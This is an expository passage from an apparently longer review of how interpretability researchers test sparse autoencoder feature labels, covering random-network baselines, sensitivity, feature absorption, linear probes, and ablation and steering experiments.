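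In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the control with fresh random numbers scored near chance, so the scoring method can give low scores to features that have no consistent theme. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained versions, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

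The researchers conclude that a high average score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found anything the model learned. They still consider such scores useful, but recommend routinely comparing them with scores from a random network. They don't claim that SAEs find no more in trained models than in random ones.

### Real features with nothing learned behind them

A random network can have real features because the text already has structure before the network processes it. Suppose that the activity entering a layer is a sum of a few directions out of many, one for each word or property that is present. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the mostly empty list of what is present and the columns of $D$ are the directions, then a layer that multiplies the activity by a table of random weights $W$ gives

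$$\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}\quad\Rightarrow\quad W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but $\mathbf{z}$ stays the same, so an SAE may still recover it. Real layers also do more than multiply by a matrix. In the team's small simulations, random layers that did so seemed to preserve this structure and perhaps sharpen it. The team leaves open which of the two effects explains the scores.

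Researchers made a related point about the first version of the paper in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Features that are active on a single word are the easiest to label, and all the features the paper printed from random networks were of this kind. One commenter blamed the evaluation method and predicted that, on closer inspection, features from random networks would look much worse than those from real language models. Another would not expect an SAE on a random network to find, for example, a feature that tracks a token's position in the text.

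The paper's own measurements support the reply. For each feature, the team calculated the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each token $t$ in its top examples, and then the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Entropy is 0 if the feature is active on only one token and 3 if its activation is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in the random versions, where features spread over many tokens tended to score badly. Some features in the trained model were spread over many tokens and still scored well. These are better evidence that the model had learned something, but an average over all features hides them among the single-word ones.

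This reply is a good defence of SAEs but not of the scores. It also shows that comparison with a random network doesn't test whether a label is correct. "The word 'small'" would be a correct label for a feature in a random network, but it would reveal nothing about what training had added. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes this as the difference between features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, and features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. An auditor usually wants to find features of the model.

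Some of the labels also seem to be wrong, judging by the top examples printed beside them. One feature of a random network is active on "small", but its label covers adjectives of size in general. Another is active on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but its label describes people or entities with authority over something. A third is active on the letters "lat" in "latimes" and "Dovlatov", but its label covers common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives "often possessing relevance to the surrounding text". Nearly any snippet fits that description, so the label would get an excellent score on a test that used only activating texts. Trained models have the same problem. One of their features is active on "Development" in the names of economic development bodies, but its label covers economics, business, growth and progress.

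### Random directions inside the SAE

Researchers can also leave the language model as it is and randomize parts of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 features each. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In the third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could adjust only the decoder and each feature's threshold.

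They then labelled 200 features from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 top examples, and a second copy of the model tested the label on 50 texts that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 random texts that didn't. The ordinary SAE scored 0.90 on average, and the SAE whose directions had to stay near their starting values scored 0.88. The ordinary SAE's score is 0.40 above guessing but only 0.02 above the restricted SAE's, which makes it much less impressive.

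That baseline is less random than it sounds, though. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned component of up to 0.6 at right angles to it. Two unrelated directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 could reflect substantial learning. Training could also change the encoder, which determines what texts activate a feature. A label based on those texts could therefore be accurate even if the decoder's direction were random.

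The version with the random encoder is a better baseline for labels. It did much worse, but about 30% of its features still scored above 0.7. If the sample was representative, this SAE had roughly 22,000 features with fairly good labels, even though the weights that determine what each one responds to were never trained. Someone who browses such an SAE for good examples will therefore find plenty. This result agrees with the finding that random directions in BERT had top sentences as meaningful as those of neurons.

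Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, to test how many an SAE would find. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones, even though their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. The team sees these results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

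Small differences in label scores between SAEs also need some caution, because the scores came from a single run, while the team repeated its other measurements. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited a standard set of SAE quality measures and found that results for the same SAE varied more between random seeds than researchers had assumed. Even with the most reliable measure, it was hard to tell variants of one design apart.

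### Scoring a feature without a label

A low score can mean that the feature has no clear theme or that the explainer described the theme badly. Paulo and Belrose separate these two causes by testing the feature without a label. They count a feature as interpretable if a person who has seen some activating examples can tell other activating texts from inactive ones, even if nobody can put the theme into words. Their intruder test checks this by asking a judge to find the one inactive text among five. Because the judge has no label to defend, the test also removes one source of label confirmation.

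In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, people judged 105 features instead of 56 and were right about as often as before, 64% of the time. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83, and people did slightly better than the model on most features. This suggests that the model was not relying on patterns that people can't see.

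The researchers also compared the intruder test with the usual label scores for the same features:

| SAE or transcoder trained on | Features | Judge in the intruder test | Correlation with fuzzing | Correlation with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 105 | People | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 105 | Language model | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | Language model | 0.83 | 0.67 |
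| Pythia-160M | 230 | Language model | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Fuzzing agrees fairly well with the intruder test, and detection agrees less. One likely reason is that fuzzing and the intruder test both mark particular tokens, while detection shows only plain snippets. The label for the Gemma feature that is active on some uses of "is" did much better on fuzzing than on detection. That feature would probably do well in an intruder test too, because four of the five texts would have "is" marked.

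The comparison can help decide what to do with a poor label. If a feature does well in the intruder test but its label scores badly, the label probably needs rewriting. If both scores are low, a better label may not exist. But a label can still be wrong when both scores are high. The feature for "small" would be easy to recognise from four examples, and the label "words for size" would still score well against random negatives.

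The intruder test also has easy negatives, because the intruder activates some other feature and so is usually about an unrelated subject. A single-word feature from a random network would probably pass the test for the same reason that its label scores well.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper test that uses a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers, its embedding. For a new activating text with embedding $\mathbf{q}$, the test measures how much closer it is to $N$ activating examples $\mathbf{e}_i^+$ than to $N$ inactive ones $\mathbf{e}_i^-$:

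$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}_i^+)-\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}_i^-)\Big)$$

The test's results correlated at 0.78 with human intruder scores and 0.87 with fuzzing. However, the embedding model did poorly until the researchers trained it further on about 300 features, chosen because their labels scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The test needs no label, but its judgement of similarity comes partly from features that were easy to label, which may explain some of its agreement with fuzzing.

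### An experiment in which nearly every label failed

Label scores can also be surprisingly low. The 2026 forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* examined 40 random features from an SAE with about 262,000 features, trained on a late layer of Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote labels from each feature's five strongest examples. A later version of Claude tested them on the examples ranked 6 to 15, mixed with texts that activated other features. The post also tested labels based on written descriptions of the model's activity, which came from a tool that Anthropic had recently released.

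All the methods scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. A third test compared embeddings of the labels and the texts. About 40% of the labels were closer to the inactive texts than to the activating ones, compared with about 50% expected for random labels. With only 40 features, that difference could easily be due to chance.

One feature shows what may have gone wrong. Its top three examples are about selling on Redbubble, an online shop for printed goods. The fourth looks like a question-and-answer page from a honey seller, the seventh is a note about software fixes, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about an Indian bandit. The label from the top five examples was about the word "Redbubble" and common words in instructions for using the site. It didn't cover the honey page, even though the explainer was given that page. The label based on written descriptions, about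 online product listings and selling guides, covered the honey page but not the software note or the bandit article.

The author blames the way the examples were divided, because labels from the strongest examples often fail to describe weaker ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but it seems insufficient because in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, labels written from the strongest activations scored well above chance on texts from the whole activation range. Examples ranked 6 to 15 should be easier than those texts. This SAE may have had unusually poor features, or the scoring may have contained an error. The author acknowledges that the tests could be broken.

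The sample is small and comes from a single SAE, so it can't show how labels perform in general. But bad luck with the test texts can't explain the results. Each method classified 800 snippets on each test, and chance in drawing them would usually move the average by only about two points.

Testing a feature with an obvious label would have helped show whether a chance-level score came from the label or the test. The author reports labels such as "currency symbols", which a program can find without a language model. If the activating texts contained currency symbols at the marked tokens and the scorer still did no better than chance, the test would be at fault. If they contained none, the label would be wrong.

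### Controls that a merely plausible label fails

A correct label should keep its score on a collection that the explainer never saw, as long as the label names the kinds of text it applies to. The explainer's and scorer's texts should come from different documents or sources, not just be different snippets. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, two of the three top snippets for a random network's feature active on "tasks" contain almost the same sentence promoting the same cryptocurrency. If the explainer gets one and the scorer gets the other, the label is tested on text much like what the explainer saw.

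Swapping labels between features checks whether a label describes its own feature better than it describes others. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* used a test of this kind on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of classifiers. The researchers scored every label on every neuron and measured how consistently correct pairs scored higher than wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation reached 0.88 over all inputs but only 0.66 over the mixture of top and random inputs.

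For a feature whose function is unknown, a researcher can score its label and 19 labels from other features on the same texts. If the label were no better than the others, it would come first only one time in 20. The test is more informative if the 19 labels come from features with similar directions or similar top texts, because labels from random features are easy to outscore. For example, a label about Python loops will outscore one about cooking on nearly any feature that responds to code. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, 19 extra detection scores would cost about 11 cents per feature.

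These controls expose different mistakes. In the examples below, the label "recipes" comes from a cookery website, but the feature responds to step-by-step instructions of any kind:

| Feature responds to | Label | Random negatives | New collection | Near misses | Swap with similar features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "small" | "words for size" | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Step-by-step instructions | "recipes" | Passes | Fails | May pass | May pass |
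| The word "small", in a random network | "the word 'small'" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

"Words for size" fails the swap test because it describes a feature for "large" just as well. "Recipes" may pass both the near-miss and swap tests if all the texts come from the cookery website, where nearly all the instructions are recipes. The last label passes every test because it is correct, and only a comparison with a random network shows that the feature needed no training.

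Random baselines apply mainly to averages over many features. If a trained model's labels average 0.85 and a random network's average 0.83, nobody can tell from the scores which labels depend on something learned. Comparing features that are active on a similar variety of tokens is more useful. Few features in a random network are active on many different words and still have a good label, so such a feature in a trained model is stronger evidence of learning.

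Researchers have begun to report baselines for other properties of SAEs too. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* measures how well an SAE's directions reappear in a second training run and compares each result with the result for random directions. In some runs with limited computing power, the reconstruction error seemed to have levelled off while the similarity between the two runs' directions was still within 1.5% of the random result. Someone who looked only at reconstruction error could have started labelling directions that another run would not reproduce.

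## Texts that fit the label but leave the feature silent

A list of the texts that activate a feature most can't show which texts fit the label but leave the feature silent, because every text on the list activates it. Suppose a feature is active on prices, scores and counts but never on dates. An explainer that receives only activating texts will label it "numbers". If a fifth of the numbers in ordinary text are in dates, the feature's sensitivity to numbers is only 80%. Yet the label would still score 97.5% accuracy on a detection test with 100 activating snippets and 100 random inactive ones, 5 of which contain a date.

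### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

To measure precision, researchers need only the texts on which a feature is active, and software can list those. To measure sensitivity, they need a representative set of texts that fit the label, whether or not the feature is active on them. A language model could write such texts, but perhaps in the wrong proportions. Asked for sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge, it might name the bridge every time and never produce "we drove over from Marin in the fog". This is part of why Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity difficult to measure, especially for abstract features.

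Researchers can instead search existing text. In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (July 2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance to the labels of four features from the Claude 3 Sonnet study. They kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 and counted a feature as active if it activated on any token in the snippet.

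The search found too little text about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. If one snippet in 50,000 were about the bridge, 160,000 snippets would contain about three. The other three features were inactive on most snippets about their concepts. For example, the tourist attractions feature was inactive on a passage about Angkor Wat, and the brain sciences feature on one about why nerve fibres don't grow through scar tissue.

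Some other features were more sensitive, but no one would have found them from their labels. The feature active on the most brain science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people. The researchers could not make sense of the feature active on the most transit snippets. The best result was for tourist attractions, where a feature for their history was active on every snippet rated 9 or above, but not on all the lower-rated ones.

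The brain sciences result may partly reflect a label that was too broad. The feature's top examples were mostly about books and courses on the brain and mind. If the label had been "books and courses about the brain", the passage on nerve fibres would not have counted as a miss. A test that starts from a label can't easily distinguish an insensitive feature from a badly worded label.

### Measuring sensitivity without a label

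Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by generating texts from examples instead of the label. For each feature, they took 15 activating snippets from 2 million tokens, choosing the ten strongest and sampling five others with a preference for stronger activations. Each snippet included up to ten tokens on either side of the active one. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the snippets with the active tokens marked and asked for new texts that kept whatever the examples shared and varied only in the ways the examples varied. For a feature active on "watermelon", one new text described a watermelon-eating competition at a birthday party. They then ran ten new texts per feature through the model and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share that activated it, however weakly.

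In early trials, the team also gave the text-writing model a machine-written label. The texts it wrote with the label activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

The most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million features, part of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Most features had high sensitivity, but sensitivity ranged from 0 to 1. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. So a feature with a high-scoring label can still miss most of the texts that resemble its examples, although this was uncommon in the sample. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

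Ten texts per feature is a small test. A feature with a true sensitivity of 70% would score 50% or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 features that scored this low may have done so by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the 23 that scored 20% or less, because the same feature would score that low only about once in 600 tests. Eight features with high-scoring labels had a sensitivity of zero. For three of these, the test texts may explain the result, because they began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature and so gave the model no earlier context.

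The team ran a blind comparison to check whether the failed texts resembled the examples. Annotators rated how similar each text was to several activating examples. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as "unrelated". This is good evidence that someone who wrote a label from the examples would expect the feature to be active on the failed texts. It doesn't rule out that the feature responds to something narrower that people don't notice in the examples.

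Average sensitivity is lower in wider SAEs, which have more features. Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, it was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. At a given width, SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained when the team adjusted for how often features were active.

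These averages leave out many features. The team excluded any feature that had fewer than 15 activating examples or was inactive on more than a tenth of its examples after they were shortened. This removed 51% of the features sampled from the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% from the widest. The averages therefore describe fairly common features that need little context, and results for rare or context-dependent features could be better or worse.

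Tian and colleagues also tested 112 smaller SAEs of seven designs and report that sensitivity fell with width in all seven. However, an appendix table lists average sensitivities between 0.978 and 0.987 after the exclusions at every width from 4,000 to 65,000 features, which would leave almost no decline. The column may instead show the share of shortened examples that still activate a feature, which one would expect to average near 0.98 once every feature below 90% is excluded. The decline in the larger Gemma Scope SAEs is better documented.

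### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

One known cause of misses is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified and named in *A is for Absorption*. A general feature stops activating on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature has taken over its role there. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a number feature that stops activating on dates once the SAE has a separate feature for dates.

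The sparsity penalty in SAE training explains why this happens. Suppose that the model represents "number" by a direction $\mathbf{n}$ and "date" by a direction $\mathbf{d}$, both of length one and at right angles. The text "17 apples" produces the activity $\mathbf{n}$. If every date contains a number, "17 May" produces $\mathbf{n}+\mathbf{d}$. An SAE could represent these texts in two ways:

| Text | Number feature | Date feature | Sum of activations |
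|---|---|---|---|
| "17 apples", with or without absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "17 May", without absorption | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "17 May", with full absorption | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without absorption, the number and date features have decoder directions $\mathbf{n}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, and both must be active to reconstruct "17 May". With full absorption, the date feature's decoder direction becomes $\mathbf{n}+\mathbf{d}$, so it can reconstruct "17 May" alone. The number feature's encoder weights become $\mathbf{n}-\mathbf{d}$, so the feature is off on "17 May" because $(\mathbf{n}-\mathbf{d})\cdot(\mathbf{n}+\mathbf{d})=0$. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but absorption lowers the penalty on active features.

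Chanin and colleagues prove that every step towards absorption helps. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with encoder weights $\mathbf{n}-\delta\mathbf{d}$ for the number feature and a decoder direction of $\mathbf{d}+\delta\mathbf{n}$ for the date feature. The reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$, and the average sum of activations is

$$P(\text{date})\,(2-\delta)+P(\text{other number}),$$

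which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The proof lets the date feature's direction grow longer than one. If its length had to stay at one, as in Bricken and colleagues' SAE, the date feature would need an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ on "17 May", which is still less than 2.

The number feature's top examples would be prices and scores, and the date feature's would be dates. A reader would label the features "numbers" and "dates", and nothing in the examples would show that the date feature now also carries the information that a date is a number.

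Chanin and colleagues tested whether features in a Gemma Scope SAE track the first letter of a word, which a program can check. Feature 6510 seems to respond to words that start with S, but it is silent on "short". The model gets the first letter of that word from another feature, which is active on variants of "short" and which most people would label "short". This feature's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's does, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes about as much. Removing it greatly reduced the model's preference for S when the model had to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers first took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

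A careful label could mention an exception for dates, since they form a clear category, but an exception for "short" is arbitrary, and nobody would guess it from the other S words.

Absorption can also be partial. In a simulation with artificial data, the general feature had an activation of 1 when its concept appeared alone and 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. In the second case, the activation dropped to zero if the general concept was somewhat weaker than usual. Some weak activations may therefore fit the label well, and a threshold meant to remove activations that don't fit would remove them too.

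Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of language-model SAEs and found absorption in every one. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer features active at once. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in the same kinds of SAE, so absorption is a plausible cause, though neither study tested this directly.

The word "absorption" also has a nearly opposite meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for cases where specific concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction for fruit. Suppose $k$ of them are present at once, each has a part of its own of length $\alpha$, and every active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features cost $\lambda k$, while one shared feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2k$. The shared feature is cheaper when

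$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

In that case the SAE keeps its fruit feature but has no pear feature. In the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, the SAE has both features, but the general one doesn't activate on some texts that fit its label.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In a Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase L and words starting with a capital L.

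Splitting is easier to notice than absorption because it is visible in the top examples. All the top examples for one of the L features have a lowercase L, so a careful reader can label that feature accurately. If the number feature split into features for prices, scores and dates, each could have a correct label and high sensitivity to its own concept. But no feature would represent numbers in general, even if the model uses that broader concept.

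Two features sometimes divide a concept arbitrarily, which Kim and colleagues call "incoherent splitting". For example, each feature may be active on some mathematical terms, with no visible difference between the two sets of terms. Each looks fine alone, so label scores don't reveal the problem. In Kim and colleagues' interface, people therefore compare pairs of similar features before judging any label.

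### Using several features together

Turner and colleagues defend SAEs by arguing that a concept may be spread over several features, so the sensitivity of one feature is weak evidence about the SAE as a whole. As partial support, they found a feature that is active very close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature is inactive. Templeton and colleagues likewise suspected that their code error feature was one of many for different kinds of error. But Turner and colleagues could not find groups of interpretable features that together accounted for all the clear instances of a concept.

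Adding features helped only modestly in one recent test. In Chanin's 2026 audit of SAE benchmarks, simple classifiers built on an SAE's best features for each task were right 74.2% of the time with one feature, 75.8% with two and 78.5% with five. Going from one feature to five removed about a sixth of the errors.

It is also hard to know which features to add. In the invented example, the number and date features together would cover all numbers. Covering every word that starts with S would require the feature labelled "short" and any others like it, which a search of the labels for "starts with S" would not find. The classifiers in Chanin's audit avoid this difficulty because their features are selected using texts already marked as fitting the concept or not.

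### SAEs designed to reduce absorption

Changing how SAEs are trained can prevent much of the absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 features in nested groups. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the model's activity by themselves, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. If the number feature is in the first group and the date feature is in a later one, the number feature has to be active on dates, because otherwise the first reconstruction would lose the fact that a date contains a number.

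In a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had a feature for female words that was active on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which now had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had a feature for "Lily" and also one for female names that was still active on "Lily".

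On the first-letter test in *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE that also had about 40 features active per token. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the ordinary SAE needed three. But it explained less of the variance in the model's activity (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

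Later designs have not clearly improved on this. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports results about level with Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a single correction to a trained SAE that cut absorption from 42% to 28% with almost no change in reconstruction. This is useful for existing SAEs, but two thirds of the absorption remains.

Low absorption doesn't guarantee high sensitivity, because the absorption score counts only misses where another feature supplies the missing information. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main feature for a letter is active on 7 of 10 words and other features cover the other 3, so sensitivity is 70% and absorption is 30%. If other features covered only 1 of those 3, absorption would fall to 10%, but sensitivity would still be 70%. This may be why Tian and colleagues found that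 sensitivity declined with width even in Matryoshka SAEs. Nesting also can't prevent a specific feature from absorbing a general one in the same group, since the two are always used in the same reconstructions.

Most absorption figures also concern spelling, and a design that does well on first letters might do worse on other concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts.

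### Training a classifier instead

Someone who already knows which concept to look for may not need an SAE. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's own activity $\mathbf{x}$, using texts that people or a program have marked as fitting the concept or not:

$$P(\text{concept present})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ to classify those texts as well as possible. Missing a date directly raises the probe's training loss, whereas an SAE's loss can fall when the number feature does not activate on dates.

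Chanin and colleagues compared probes with the best-matching feature for each letter, using the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and sensitivity $S$ as $2PS/(P+S)$. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes. The "starts with S" feature had an F1 score of 0.81, which would mean a sensitivity of 68% if its precision were perfect. SAEs with few active features tended to have precise but insensitive letter features, while those with many active features tended to have sensitive but imprecise ones.

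Probes have an advantage beyond spelling. Martin-Linares and Ling summarise the *SAEBench* results as showing that probes often match or beat SAE features when marked texts are available. They think the clearest advantage of SAEs is revealing concepts nobody had thought to look for, which a probe can't do.

A probe also depends on its training texts. If they all mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name, the probe may miss passages that only describe the bridge. Training a good probe therefore requires a representative set of texts, and sensitivity is hard to measure because it requires the same kind of set. With such a set, researchers can use the probe to check the feature. Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that did not activate the letter's features, then examined which other features were active on those words. Doing the same for the number feature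 would find the dates, and an auditor could then correct the label or add the date feature.

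## A label from inputs does not say what the feature does

Even a label that passes every test on texts describes only when a feature is active, not how it then affects the model. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active on text about business competition. When they raised its activation, the model wrote about war. The feature seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a role that neither "business competition" nor "war" would suggest alone.

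The inputs that activate a feature can differ from what the feature does because a feature has two sets of weights. Liu and Deng describe the encoder weights as reading from the model's activity and the decoder direction as writing to it. Activating texts show what the encoder responds to, but the decoder direction's effect depends on later layers.

### Removing a feature and turning it up

Ablation and steering both test a feature's effect by changing its activation while the model runs. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the model's activity at a token, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ the feature's activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction. Ablation sets the activation to zero, and steering sets it to a value $c$ that the experimenter chooses:

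$$\text{ablation: }\ \mathbf{x}\to\mathbf{x}-f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\qquad\qquad \text{steering: }\ \mathbf{x}\to\mathbf{x}+\big(c-f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Some experimenters instead steer the model by adding a fixed multiple of $\mathbf{d}_i$. Ablation shows whether the model relies on the feature in texts where the feature is active. Experimenters usually steer on texts where it is inactive, so steering can produce an effect that never occurs in ordinary use.

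If the change is small, its effect on an output $F$, such as the log-probability of a particular word, is approximately

$$F(\mathbf{x}-f_i\mathbf{d}_i)-F(\mathbf{x})\approx -f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x}).$$

The gradient $\nabla F(\mathbf{x})$ measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each direction. A ranked list of activating texts shows only the feature's activation, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$. The gradient along the feature's direction could be large, zero or negative without changing the list.

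In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by how closely their activity was associated with the model's answers. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%, although this changed the model's activity only a quarter as much. They picked this example after their main analysis, but the wider results are consistent with it. Across four pairs of model and SAE, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect. Predictions from activations and outputs alone were right in 17% to 35%, which is worse than chance, probably because the method looked only at the last token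 and so predicted no change for features inactive there.

### Labels that predicted the effect

Some labels written from inputs do predict what a feature does. When Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. The team had based both labels only on activating texts and then intervened where the features were inactive, so the effects could easily have failed to match the labels.

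The code error feature passed a more detailed test. When researchers clamped the feature to a large positive value, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. When they also added a prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the code correctly, though this result was sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. Clamping it on during other code made the model behave as if that code performed an addition.

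These are selected examples, and they all come from steering. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports ablations of features whose activity was linked to particular tasks. Removing nine of them together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Across combinations of SAE and task, the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Features chosen by activity can therefore have a large effect on accuracy as a group, but the experiment doesn't test whether the label for any one of them is right.

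### Why ten times the maximum is a weak test

An effect at ten times the maximum can come from a feature that hardly matters at ordinary strength. Suppose that a feature at its maximum adds 1 to the logit of "bridge", the score from which the model computes the word's probability, and that the effect is exactly proportional to activation. If the word starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other logits stay the same, the result is:

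| Feature's activation | Odds of "bridge" multiplied by | Probability of "bridge" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0.01% |
| A tenth of the maximum | 1.1 | 0.011% |
| The maximum | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| Ten times the maximum | 22,000 | 69% |

The steered model would talk about bridges constantly, yet removing the feature from ordinary text would change almost nothing.

Even when steering a feature has a real effect, the effect does not reliably grow with steering strength. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered features on multiple-choice questions by one, two and four standard deviations of their activation. For its selected features, the effect grew at each step in 51.8% of 8,256 feature-question pairs. If strength made no difference, three measurements would fall in that order about 17% of the time, so strength does matter, but the effect at one strength is a poor guide to the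 effect at another.

A feature's effect can also differ in kind from what its label suggests. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model whose top texts were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Adding the feature's direction at about a third of the size of the model's own activity reduced this to 34.4%, and doubling that amount reduced it to zero. The model wrote instead about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these answers soon became repetitive, so part of the change came from the model's output breaking down.

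A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. Steering it in the negative direction reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share using a collective voice ("We could say...") from 6% to 100%. The text stayed about as varied as normal. Such clean changes may be uncommon, since no others turned up in a screen of 50 Qwen features. However, much of the steered text in that screen was too damaged to judge.

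Moderate steering can have unexpected side effects too. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a range of strengths within which the model kept most of its general ability. Within that range, increasing a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion choices by 50%, as its label would predict, but it also changed the model's choices on immigration more than a feature about immigration did.

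### Labels built from effects

If the aim is to predict what a feature does, one can write the label from its effects instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two ways to do this with the usual label from activating texts. The first passes the feature's direction through the model's final normalization and multiplies it by $W_U$, the table of weights that turns activity into a score for each token:

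$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_i=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

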